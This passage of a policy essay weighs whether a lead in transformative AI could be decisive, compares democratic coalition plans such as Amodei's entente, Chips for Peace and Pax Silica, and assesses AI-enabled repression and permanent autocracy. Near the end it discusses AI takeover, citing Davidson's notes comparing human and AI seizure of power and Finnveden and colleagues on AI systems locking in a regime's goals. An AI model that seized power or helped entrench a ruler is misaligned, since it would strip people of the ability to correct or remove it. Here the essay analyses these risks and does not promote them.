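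The war also left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that even "wonder-weapons" would not remove the limits on turning military strength into political results. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show whether technology can overcome them.

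In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that faster economic growth from AGI wouldn't let a country overcome nuclear deterrence. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Now an invader risks losing cities even if it wins every battle. America's vast wealth doesn't remove that risk, and Fearon sees no reason why faster growth from AGI would.

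An attacker could escape the danger by destroying all the enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. It would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse in full. If 1,000 independent steps all had to work and each were 99.9% reliable, the chance of complete success would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Backups would improve the odds, but Fearon argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate them, so the attacker would be risking its own cities without knowing its chance of success.

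The other way out is a near-perfect defence. Fearon doubts that anyone could build one, and notes that missiles are not the only way to deliver a bomb. Smugglers move large amounts of drugs across guarded borders, and they might smuggle small nuclear devices too. Russia responded to worries about American missile defence by working on a nuclear-powered torpedo, among other things. A country that feared for its submarines at sea could keep some in a large lake, where enemy ships and submarines couldn't reach them.

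Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that can control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks this is fanciful. A more serious weakness in his argument is that many of his countermeasures take time. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading country might be ready to strike within months, before its rival has hidden any more weapons. But a rival with some submarines already at sea doesn't need new countermeasures to make an attack frightening. Fearon has the better argument for the United States and China, because an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, so the defender can deter an attack by leaving its success in doubt.

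The same reasoning offers little reassurance to the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally would take risks for them. It also implies that China is as well protected from the United States as the United States is from China. That weakens Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal, since he expects Beijing to accept American terms once it knows it has lost.

### Theft and slow adoption

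Even if a long enough lead would be decisive, a country might not be able to keep one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead, because the next-best AI would be nearly as useful to a defender as the best one is to an attacker. They doubt that any country can get so far ahead while others can steal its models. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five stops the best-resourced state hackers. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers. And a government that thought it was about to lose for good might sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

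Aschenbrenner cites the laboratories' poor security as evidence that China could catch up, but if theft is that easy, the leading country cannot build a decisive lead either. He proposes locking down the laboratories, which would help. Stolen weights are also less useful to a country with few chips, since it could run fewer copies of the automated scientists. But a lead as short as today's would be decisive only if AI progress became extremely fast.

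Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that if AI systems find better ways to train AI systems, which then find still better ways, a small lead could grow before anyone could steal the technology behind it. Nobody knows whether such gains would continue or soon run out, and much of the disagreement about decisive advantage depends on the answer.

A third group of doubters thinks that inventing a technology matters less than adopting it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier technologies with many uses for the view that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. An army's strength depends largely on how many good weapons it has, and someone has to manufacture them. Fearon similarly argues that even if an AI has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people still have to build the factories, make thousands of small decisions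 and train soldiers to use it.

On this view, the country that reaches AGI second could still benefit more from it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to be a "fast follower", letting Americans do the difficult research and then using the results better. Robots might eventually remove much of the delay, as Aschenbrenner expects, but somebody has to build the first robot factories at human speed, and a follower could use that time to catch up.

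### If the advantage is large but not decisive

A decisive advantage is possible, then, but it requires very fast AI progress, good security and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. A large advantage that falls short of that is more plausible, and it could still lead to almost all the harms Altman lists. Fearon thinks that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its opponent considers less than vital, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. China might find it easier to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An autocracy could also spy more effectively and put pressure on weaker countries.

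These are good reasons for democracies to protect their laboratories and keep up with China in military AI, but much weaker reasons for racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that without a decisive advantage, the leader could not dominate the other countries if they resisted together. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense if being a year late means permanent defeat. If it means a difficult few years, Congress can weigh AGI against submarines, chip factories and other sources of national strength.

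The authoritarian peril doesn't depend on which country reaches superintelligence first. The Chinese Communist Party would need obedient robots and good surveillance to make itself impossible to remove from power at home, and it could have both a few years after the United States did. An American victory would prevent this only if the United States were willing and able to deny China the technology or overthrow its government. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would instead give China some of the benefits of superintelligence and a promise of non-interference.

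## What would a coalition of democracies do, and who would belong to it?

Aschenbrenner and Altman wanted the United States to lead a group of allies, but they wrote more about the danger of losing than about what the allies would do together. In 2024, Dario Amodei proposed a plan for winning the competition with autocracies, and Cullen O'Keefe proposed one based on rules that bind everyone who takes part. The US government has since built its own coalition, which includes some countries ruled by hereditary monarchs.

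### Amodei's entente

In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. He expects much of that progress to follow from the technology itself. He sees no similar reason for AI to favour democracy, because it would also make propaganda and surveillance more effective. Democracies would have to secure that outcome themselves, and he suggests an "entente strategy" with five parts:

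1. The coalition secures its own supply of chips.
2. It builds more powerful AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
4. It uses its AI to gain military superiority.
5. It offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy.

As more countries accept the offer, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Amodei hopes they will eventually be better off accepting it too, giving up the competition in return for the benefits. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and many people thought liberal democracy had won for good.

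The offer only works if the coalition's AI is hard to get elsewhere. Kenya's government, for example, has little reason to support the coalition if a Chinese company will give it a model that is almost as good. So the coalition has to stay well ahead, which is why Amodei wants it to scale quickly. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, attacks this part of the plan as a race that both sides would lose.

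Autocrats may also find the offer less attractive than Amodei hopes. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the new part of his plan is that the coalition would use AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing and then turn the same technology against them. Amodei imagines every citizen carrying an AI that dictators can't block and that is as skilled as Srđa Popović, one of the activists who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A ruler who accepted those terms would be inviting his own overthrow. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal avoids this problem by promising not to interfere in China's affairs, but it leaves the Communist Party in power, and the coalition can't credibly offer it alongside Amodei's.

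Amodei could answer that an isolated government facing a much stronger opponent would have to accept whatever terms it could get. That may be true of a small dictatorship, but it is less convincing for China, which would still have nuclear weapons.

Amodei took the name from the title of a then-forthcoming RAND paper, which he wrote in a footnote set out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper with that title in the two years since. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) is the closest. It describes six possible strategies and argues that American plans concentrate too much on the technology itself. The best-known version of the entente is therefore still a few paragraphs in Amodei's essay, where he doesn't say who would decide when the coalition should use its military superiority.

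### Chips for Peace

Three months before Amodei's essay, O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a coalition with more obligations. O'Keefe is a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI. Like Amodei, he invokes President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, in which the United States offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting the spread of weapons. Members would have three duties:

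- They would regulate the most capable AI systems within their borders, to prevent disasters such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control of an AI.
- They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members, through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- They would work together to keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members, using export controls and better security for model weights.

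Each duty makes the others easier to accept, because the benefits compensate countries for following the safety rules and the export controls stop outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring those rules.

O'Keefe doesn't expect governments to let an international regulator control their AI companies, so an international body would write the standards and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and powerful members such as the United States would use their intelligence services to look for violations. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access to advanced chips. This is a serious threat because the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced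 chips.

Expulsion would work less well against a country that already had what it needed. O'Keefe warns that a member could accept shared chips and model weights and then leave. He also admits that if governments began building advanced AI themselves, they would be harder to regulate than companies. The United States would be the hardest member to restrain. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory stop supplying it, but that would be a drastic step because it helps defend them both. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the most powerful members but doesn't specify them.

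The two plans also differ on membership. Amodei's coalition exists to promote democracy. O'Keefe would build his around democracies because they control the supply chain, but he would admit most states that accept the rules. He leaves open whether to exclude autocracies, and he thinks the coalition might have to admit China if China builds its own chip industry, because the export controls would then be much less effective.

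A related proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. The United States and its allies could also train the most powerful models in a joint project. An autocracy with strict safety rules could be certified and buy chips, while a democracy with lax ones could not. That makes sense if the main danger is an accident, but it does little about tyranny, because a police state could follow every safety rule while using AI to watch its citizens.

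### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic writes much more about keeping a lead than about a coalition's duties. It expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and describes two ways the competition might look by then.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, which attracts more allies, whose support strengthens the lead. The United States also has more influence over Beijing on trade and AI safety.

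In the second, Washington has left the controls as they are or loosened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres in many poorer countries, which gives the Communist Party influence there, and Chinese hackers have broken into important systems around the world.

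Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning which countries have the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, meaning how well countries use AI in business and government;
- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world uses;
- resilience, meaning which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

It ranks intelligence first and sets resilience aside. That is a large omission in an argument about democracy, because the collapse of an elected government under mass unemployment would do more harm than a loss of market share.

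Anthropic illustrates why a lead matters with one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners early access in April 2026, and the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses. This is good evidence that even a few months' lead can matter for defence, but it doesn't show that a lead has to last two years.

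The longer lead depends on compute. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output come from a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, which compares the total processing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia plan to make. On those figures, Nvidia would produce 25 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, so the total American advantage in new chips is larger.

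But Anthropic also cites a study estimating that, under tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies. The ratio is probably lower because it covers all the compute those companies can use, including chips they already own, not just Huawei's new output. Even 11 to 1 is a big advantage, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese models are currently several months behind despite a severe shortage of chips.

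Anthropic explains this by saying that Chinese companies get around the controls. It notes that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips and not their use over the internet. It accuses Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", in which they use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on those answers.

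It therefore recommends three sets of policies. The US government should spend more on catching smugglers, restrict the use of foreign data centres, and tighten the rules on chip-making equipment. Congress should make distillation attacks clearly illegal and help companies share information about them. The government should also promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

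All three policies would help Anthropic's business by holding back cheaper Chinese competitors, protecting its models from imitation and opening foreign markets. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell chips to China. These interests don't prove either company wrong, and anyone can check the court cases and estimates of chip production. But the choice of only two scenarios favours Anthropic's policies, because neither describes a world in which the United States adopts all three and China still keeps up, or one in which an American government misuses its lead.

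The allies have little independent power in the first scenario. Every leading AI company is American, while other democracies supply machines and memory chips and buy the AI. Anthropic predicts that Chinese companies would compete only in "a narrow group of autocracies", which implies that other autocracies would buy American AI too.

### OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates

At least one programme presented as a way to spread democratic AI already includes an autocracy. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries to help governments build data centres and use its models. It said the programme would offer "democratic AI" as an alternative to authoritarian versions that governments would use to concentrate power. Two weeks later, it announced the first partner, the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties.

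Stargate UAE is a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 agreed to build it, and the Emirates also promised to invest in American data centres. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, but the same family leads both the Emirati government and the company building the data centre.

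The project makes more sense as a way to get computing power quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Fast construction is therefore very valuable, and a government with plenty of money and energy, and little opposition to its building plans, can offer it. The Carnegie Endowment itself concludes that democracies should pool their land, electricity, capital and supply chains, because no single democracy can build all the AI infrastructure the world needs.

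Policy researchers have also become more supportive of cooperation with the Gulf states. The Center for a New American Security, which had proposed its own technology alliance in 2020, later advised Washington to keep developing secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. CNAS (2025) recommended safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in compute, but these wouldn't protect Emirati dissidents.

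### Pax Silica

The closest thing to an AI coalition is Pax Silica, a group the US State Department organised to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Its founding members signed a declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. By mid-January it had nine signatories, Varghese reported in *Major move*: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. Six hold competitive national elections. One party still governs Singapore, and ruling families govern Qatar and the Emirates.

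Canada and the European Union were only guests. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts the Netherlands as a member, which would bring in ASML, but Varghese doesn't list that country. The institute also notes that the American national security strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

The group has grown since then, but sources disagree about its size. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gave it 35 members after a summit in June. In October, *Pax Silica* (2026), a Philippine newspaper column, counted 24 signatories and said Taiwan was taking part without having signed. The larger number may include countries that only endorsed a statement at the summit.

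Membership clearly doesn't depend on being a democracy, since Qatar was admitted ahead of Canada. Good relations with Washington and what each country can contribute explain the membership better. The Gulf states have money and energy, Japan and South Korea make chips and equipment, and the Philippines has nickel. Canada has minerals and cheap electricity too, so it may be a guest rather than a member partly because of its quarrels with the Trump administration.

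American officials also had diplomatic goals that had little to do with AI. Reuters' *Qatar and UAE to join US-led effort to bolster technology supply chain* (2026) described the group as part of an effort to bring Israel and the Gulf states together. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* celebrated Israel and Qatar joining within 48 hours of each other, after decades of diplomats struggling to get them to the same table. Bringing these states together may well be worthwhile, but it is different from building a coalition of democracies.

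Membership based on good relations with Washington also ties the coalition's reputation to American foreign policy. A critic in Current Affairs rejects Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and accuses the United States of having just invaded one country while trying to starve another into submission. Supporters of the entente can answer that a democracy may behave badly abroad and still be much better than a dictatorship. But other governments would have to live with the coalition's military superiority, and they would judge the coalition partly by how the United States behaves.

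The Philippines is an example of what can happen when a democracy joins. The American and Philippine governments want to build a manufacturing hub on about 1,620 hectares in New Clark City, north of Manila, where factories would process nickel and other minerals for use in chips. In November 2026, the Philippine ambassador in Washington said Congress would hold hearings on the plan (Daily Tribune, *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress*, 2026). Critics fear the hub will displace farming, fishing and indigenous communities.

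Angelo Kairos dela Cruz, who runs a Philippine climate policy institute, expects his country to control little more than the raw materials and the labour. In *Pax Silica debate a 'straw man'?* (2026), he also complains that people discuss the project as though Filipinos had to choose between the United States and China. He would prefer neutrality. The Philippine and US governments still hoped to sign an agreement by the end of the year. Qatar and the Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration within weeks of its launch, without a comparable public debate. A coalition that wants to act quickly may therefore find monarchies easier to work with than democracies, even though public debate is one of the things it is supposed to defend.

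### Selling chips to China

All the plans for a democratic coalition involve keeping the best chips from rivals, but American policy has wavered on this too. It wavered first over the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in 2025, then reversed the decision. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded the president by arguing that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them.

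On 8 December 2025, three days before the Pax Silica signing, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained banned from sale to China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began deciding such sales case by case instead of generally refusing them, and capped exports of these chips to China at half the amount sold in the United States. Beijing reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying them at first, so large sales did not immediately follow.

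Huang's argument has some merit. If Chinese companies build their software around Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers, and Washington can threaten to cut off supplies later. But a Chinese company can use the chips to train better models in the meantime. In its second scenario, Anthropic lists licensed sales of American chips among the things that would help China, because they would free Huawei to export its own chips.

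The decision is also hard to explain by regime type. An administration that thought an autocratic lead in AI would be catastrophic might accept the United Arab Emirates as a partner against China, but it would need a very good reason to sell advanced chips to China.

### The case for admitting autocracies

Defenders of a broad coalition argue that it denies China partners. If the United States refuses to sell AI to the Emirates, Huawei can offer its own chips, and Emirati money and electricity might support Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the alternative, a "strategy of control", in which the best AI stays within a small club of American allies such as Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. A small club would be easier to police, but it would leave most of the world's customers to China.

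Historical precedent partly supports the defenders. The best-known entente, formed before the First World War, joined Britain and France with tsarist Russia. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and it stayed in the alliance after becoming a democracy. Both alliances had autocratic members because their purpose was to resist a particular opponent. An AI coalition could likewise include autocracies if its purpose were to keep China from gaining a decisive advantage.

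That purpose is narrower than Amodei's. He wants to reward countries for supporting a strategy that promotes democracy, but a monarchy that receives chips without changing how it governs is being rewarded for something else. AI also makes this compromise riskier than it was in the Cold War. American weapons helped friendly dictators fight their enemies, but the dictators still needed soldiers and police to stay in power. If Amodei is right that AI could replace those people, the coalition could help an ally's ruling family make itself impossible to remove.

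Democracies could reduce this danger by keeping the most capable models for themselves, renting out access that they could withdraw, and attaching conditions about surveillance. Middle East AI News reports that the Emirates has proposed a system that would let Pax Silica members verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Such a system might provide some of the technology for these measures, and it could help catch smugglers who send chips to China. But it would protect people in Abu Dhabi only if the members agreed that spying on a ruler's critics was an unauthorised use.

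## How much worse would an autocratic winner be?

The plans for a coalition of democracies all assume that an autocratic victory would be a disaster. The harm has three parts: repression at home, domination abroad and permanence. The evidence for them varies greatly. On repression, economists have measured how Chinese police use AI, but there is no precedent for a regime that could not end.

The Chinese Communist Party could use AI against its own citizens even if China reached transformative AI second. Repression inside China therefore makes a Chinese win worse than a democratic one only if winning would make that repression more severe or harder to end.

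### Why dictators have needed people

A dictator can't watch or arrest millions of people himself. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. People like these cost money, and some may refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Romania that December, the army changed sides, and within days soldiers executed the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu.

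AI could replace the informers first, since software can already read messages and recognise faces. Replacing the men who held their fire in Leipzig would take robots that can control a crowd, and no government has a force of such robots yet.

The best evidence on the first step comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts, of which about 28,000 were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

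They tracked each prefecture over time, a prefecture being a unit of local government that usually includes a city and its surroundings. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both, so they also used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helps determine whether it breaks out in a given place too. Counting only the unrest that weather predicted, they found a larger effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

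It was harder to test whether the technology worked, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. The researchers compared how much unrest followed favourable weather in places with more and less of the technology. Where the stock of police facial recognition was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was a quarter smaller. In the simplest version of the test, chance alone would produce a result this strong 5% to 10% of the time, but the evidence was stronger when they allowed for differences in population. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. This suggests that the police systems themselves reduced the effect, and not just that some local governments were good at adopting technology.

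Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence for the argument about enforcers, although the departments still needed many officers.

A quarter less unrest still leaves three quarters of it, and Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They studied local unrest, so their results don't show whether facial recognition could prevent a mutiny or a split among the country's leaders. They also studied only China. Police in a democracy might use the same tools against protesters, and it would take a similar study of a democracy to find out how much courts and elections limit this.

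Repression seems to have helped innovation, at least in facial recognition, which counts against Altman's claim that political freedom explains the democracies' lead in AI. The study found that within two years of winning its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including more for ordinary commercial customers. Its chance of exporting also tripled.

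### What an autocracy might do abroad

An autocratic winner might conquer other countries, pressure them, or sell their rulers tools of repression. There is good data only on the sales. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mostly by searching company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215.

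The bigger difference was in who bought the technology. About half of China's deals were with mature democracies. But after allowing for trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, the researchers found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature one. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. The researchers counted countries as autocracies or weak democracies if they scored below 7 on Polity, a standard index of democracy that runs from −10 to 10.

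These governments were also more likely to buy from China when they faced unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The researchers found no such pattern among mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. American companies might keep quiet about sales to dictators, which would distort a comparison based on announcements, but leaving out American exports made little difference.

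The technology's effect once it arrived is less clear. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The same seems to have happened in countries that bought from the United States, though that estimate is less precise. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the imports caused the decline, since rulers who wanted more control may have both bought the technology and weakened elections. Only one of the 21 heavy buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 light buyers. If those six transitions had been spread at random among the 44 countries, the heavy buyers would have had one or none about 11% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence.

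A Chinese lead would therefore probably give more governments better tools of repression, even if China conquered no one. American companies have also sold such tools to worsening regimes, but a democratic government could at least face pressure at home to stop the sales.

Nobody has comparable evidence about conquest. China has not fought a major war since 1979, when it fought Vietnam. But it claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and it has faced a stronger United States throughout, so its restraint may not last if it gains a decisive advantage. The closest test of a democracy was from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. This is mildly reassuring, but the American arsenal was small at first, and no autocracy has been in the same position for comparison.

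### Could such a regime last for ever?

If the winner's rule were permanent, every later generation would suffer the other two harms. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asked why the most extreme dictatorships of the twentieth century ended so soon. War destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, because their successors didn't want to continue their methods. In Caplan's account, such regimes are weakest at the top, and are in danger when a leader dies, when the elite disagrees, and when people near power can see that freer countries do better.

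These weaknesses are connected. A regime that wants to last needs successors who believe in it, but to avoid falling dangerously behind freer rivals, it must expose those successors to what Caplan called "demoralizing outside influences" (posted on Econlib, 2005). Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, travelled in Western Europe before he led the Soviet Union. Caplan therefore worried most about technology that helps solve the problem of succession and about moves towards world government, since a world state would have no rivals to learn from or fall behind.

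AI might help a dictator with all three weaknesses. He could use it to watch possible successors for signs of disloyalty. If AI systems did the country's research, fewer of its scientists and officials would need to study abroad. And with a decisive advantage, he could remove the foreign example. But Caplan's warning about world government also applies to democracies, because a coalition with the overwhelming power that Amodei wants would be a step towards a single world authority.

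History supports Caplan's account of how these regimes ended, although there are only a few cases. North Korea is a partial exception, since the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice despite having a much richer and freer South Korea next door. So a harsh regime can last for generations without advanced AI, but the claim that AI would make one last forever is conjecture.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, which is about half a percent per century if spread evenly. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of such a regime below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither figure assumes that an autocracy has already won a race to transformative AI, which would presumably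 make permanence much more likely.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how AI could make a regime permanent in AGI and Lock-In (2022). Their argument has three steps:

1. **Preserving the goals.** A constitution changes in practice because its authors die and later generations read it differently. Computers can copy information exactly and correct errors, so a regime could store an AI system that understands its founders' aims in detail and consult it whenever a new problem came up. It might even store a simulation of a founder's mind.
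2. **Carrying them out.** AI systems with the same aims could run the army, the police and the administration. They would check one another, and the regime could replace any system that drifted with a fresh copy.
3. **Keeping out rivals.** If the regime had overwhelming military and economic power, no other country could overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

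Exact copying is ordinary engineering, but the other requirements for lock-in are less certain. Developers would have to solve misalignment so that an AI system understands a complicated set of aims and follows them faithfully. Keeping out rivals requires a decisive advantage, and people disagree about whether anyone could gain one. Finnveden and his co-authors also argue only that lock-in is feasible, not that anyone would choose it. A dictator might want to remain free to change his mind, and a committee of party leaders would have to agree on which goals to preserve.

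Their argument applies equally to a democracy that wants to make its values permanent. An autocracy may be more likely to do this because fewer people would have to consent, but that is a judgement about politics and doesn't follow from the technology.

### Why the gap might be smaller

People who expect a smaller gap often doubt that the Chinese Communist Party wants to rule the world. Its main aim is to stay in power in China, and if it felt secure there, it might have little interest in governing a country like Brazil. Aschenbrenner himself allows that it might leave other countries alone. But even without any plan for world conquest, the party might threaten Taiwan more freely if it felt secure enough not to fear the American response.

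The Party has also changed a great deal. Under Mao it collectivised farms and launched the Cultural Revolution, but under Deng Xiaoping it let farmers sell their crops and invited foreign companies in. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships until the late 1980s and then became democracies. Autocracies can also become more autocratic, as China did in 2018 when it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency under Xi Jinping.

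These cases are evidence that autocracies can improve. But these autocracies improved because of new leaders, disagreement within the elite and public pressure, all of which AI might suppress. The cases are therefore more reassuring about an autocracy with a modest lead than about one with superintelligence. Even if the leader who won the race had moderate aims, the successor who inherited the AI might not.

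Great wealth might make rulers gentler. If AI made goods very cheap, a secure government could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost. Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* offers some support for this. It argues that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. A ruler who cared only about power could stop most of it. But Caplan thinks the brutality was mainly meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants, and AI would give a ruler who still wanted that better tools for doing it.

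A government that depends on its people's work and taxes also has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and it would lose that reason if machines did the work. The Gulf monarchies are a partial precedent. Oil lets them treat their citizens generously without giving those citizens much political power, but the migrant workers who build their cities fare much worse.

The gap also looks smaller to foreigners, because democracies have dominated other countries too. Britain and France held elections at home while ruling empires, and the United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and did not grant it independence until 1946. French democracy did little to protect Algerians during their war of independence. Still, opponents of an empire can publish and vote in a democracy. French voters approved Algerian independence in a 1962 referendum, whereas Portugal's dictatorship was still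 fighting to keep its African colonies when it fell in 1974. That suggests the type of regime makes a difference to foreigners, but a smaller one than the difference between living in a free country and living in a police state.

### A human tyrant or an AI?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has questioned the assumption that a person who used AI to seize power would at least be better than an AI that seized power itself. In rough notes from 2025 called "Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", he points out that people often fall far short of their own moral standards, while developers train AI systems to be honest, patient and helpful. Evolution has often rewarded human selfishness and cruelty, but developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can monitor its behaviour more closely.

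The main counterargument is that an AI that seized the world would have shown that its training had failed. Davidson recognises this, and thinks seizing power would count more heavily against an AI than against a human. He concludes only that the human could plausibly be worse.

His comparison is a reason not to assume that any human winner would be tolerable. But it concerns one person with power over everyone. A ruling party with about 100 million members might restrain its leader a little, unless AI made them unnecessary. The comparison applies equally to an American who used AI to seize power.

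### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

The philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as existential catastrophes. 80,000 Hours draws on his work and says such a dystopia might be as bad as extinction or worse.

The reason is that only living people can suffer. If life under the regime were so miserable that it would be better never to have been born, each new generation would add to the harm, while extinction would add nothing more. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp suggests, according to BioEdge, that people may fear extinction so much partly because they don't recognise how awful extreme agony is. Crisp was writing about suffering in general, and his point applies much more clearly to a regime that made torture common than to one that censored the news and cancelled elections.

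Many people consider extinction far worse than tyranny because they expect life under a tyranny to be worth living. People in today's dictatorships fall in love, raise children and enjoy their work, and few of them would prefer that everyone died. If a permanent autocracy resembled present-day China with more money and more surveillance, its people would lose important freedoms but keep much of what makes life good.

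The comparison also depends on whose lives count. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, considers whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who could ever be born. Counting more people makes both extinction and permanent tyranny worse. If the regime ruled as many people as a free society would have had, and made each life half as good, it would be half as bad as extinction, whatever that number was.

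How much a regime's permanence matters depends on which people we count. If we count only people alive today, a regime that lasts a century is about as bad as one that lasts a million years. But nearly all the harm comes from the chance that the regime never ends if we count everyone who might ever live.

### A range of values

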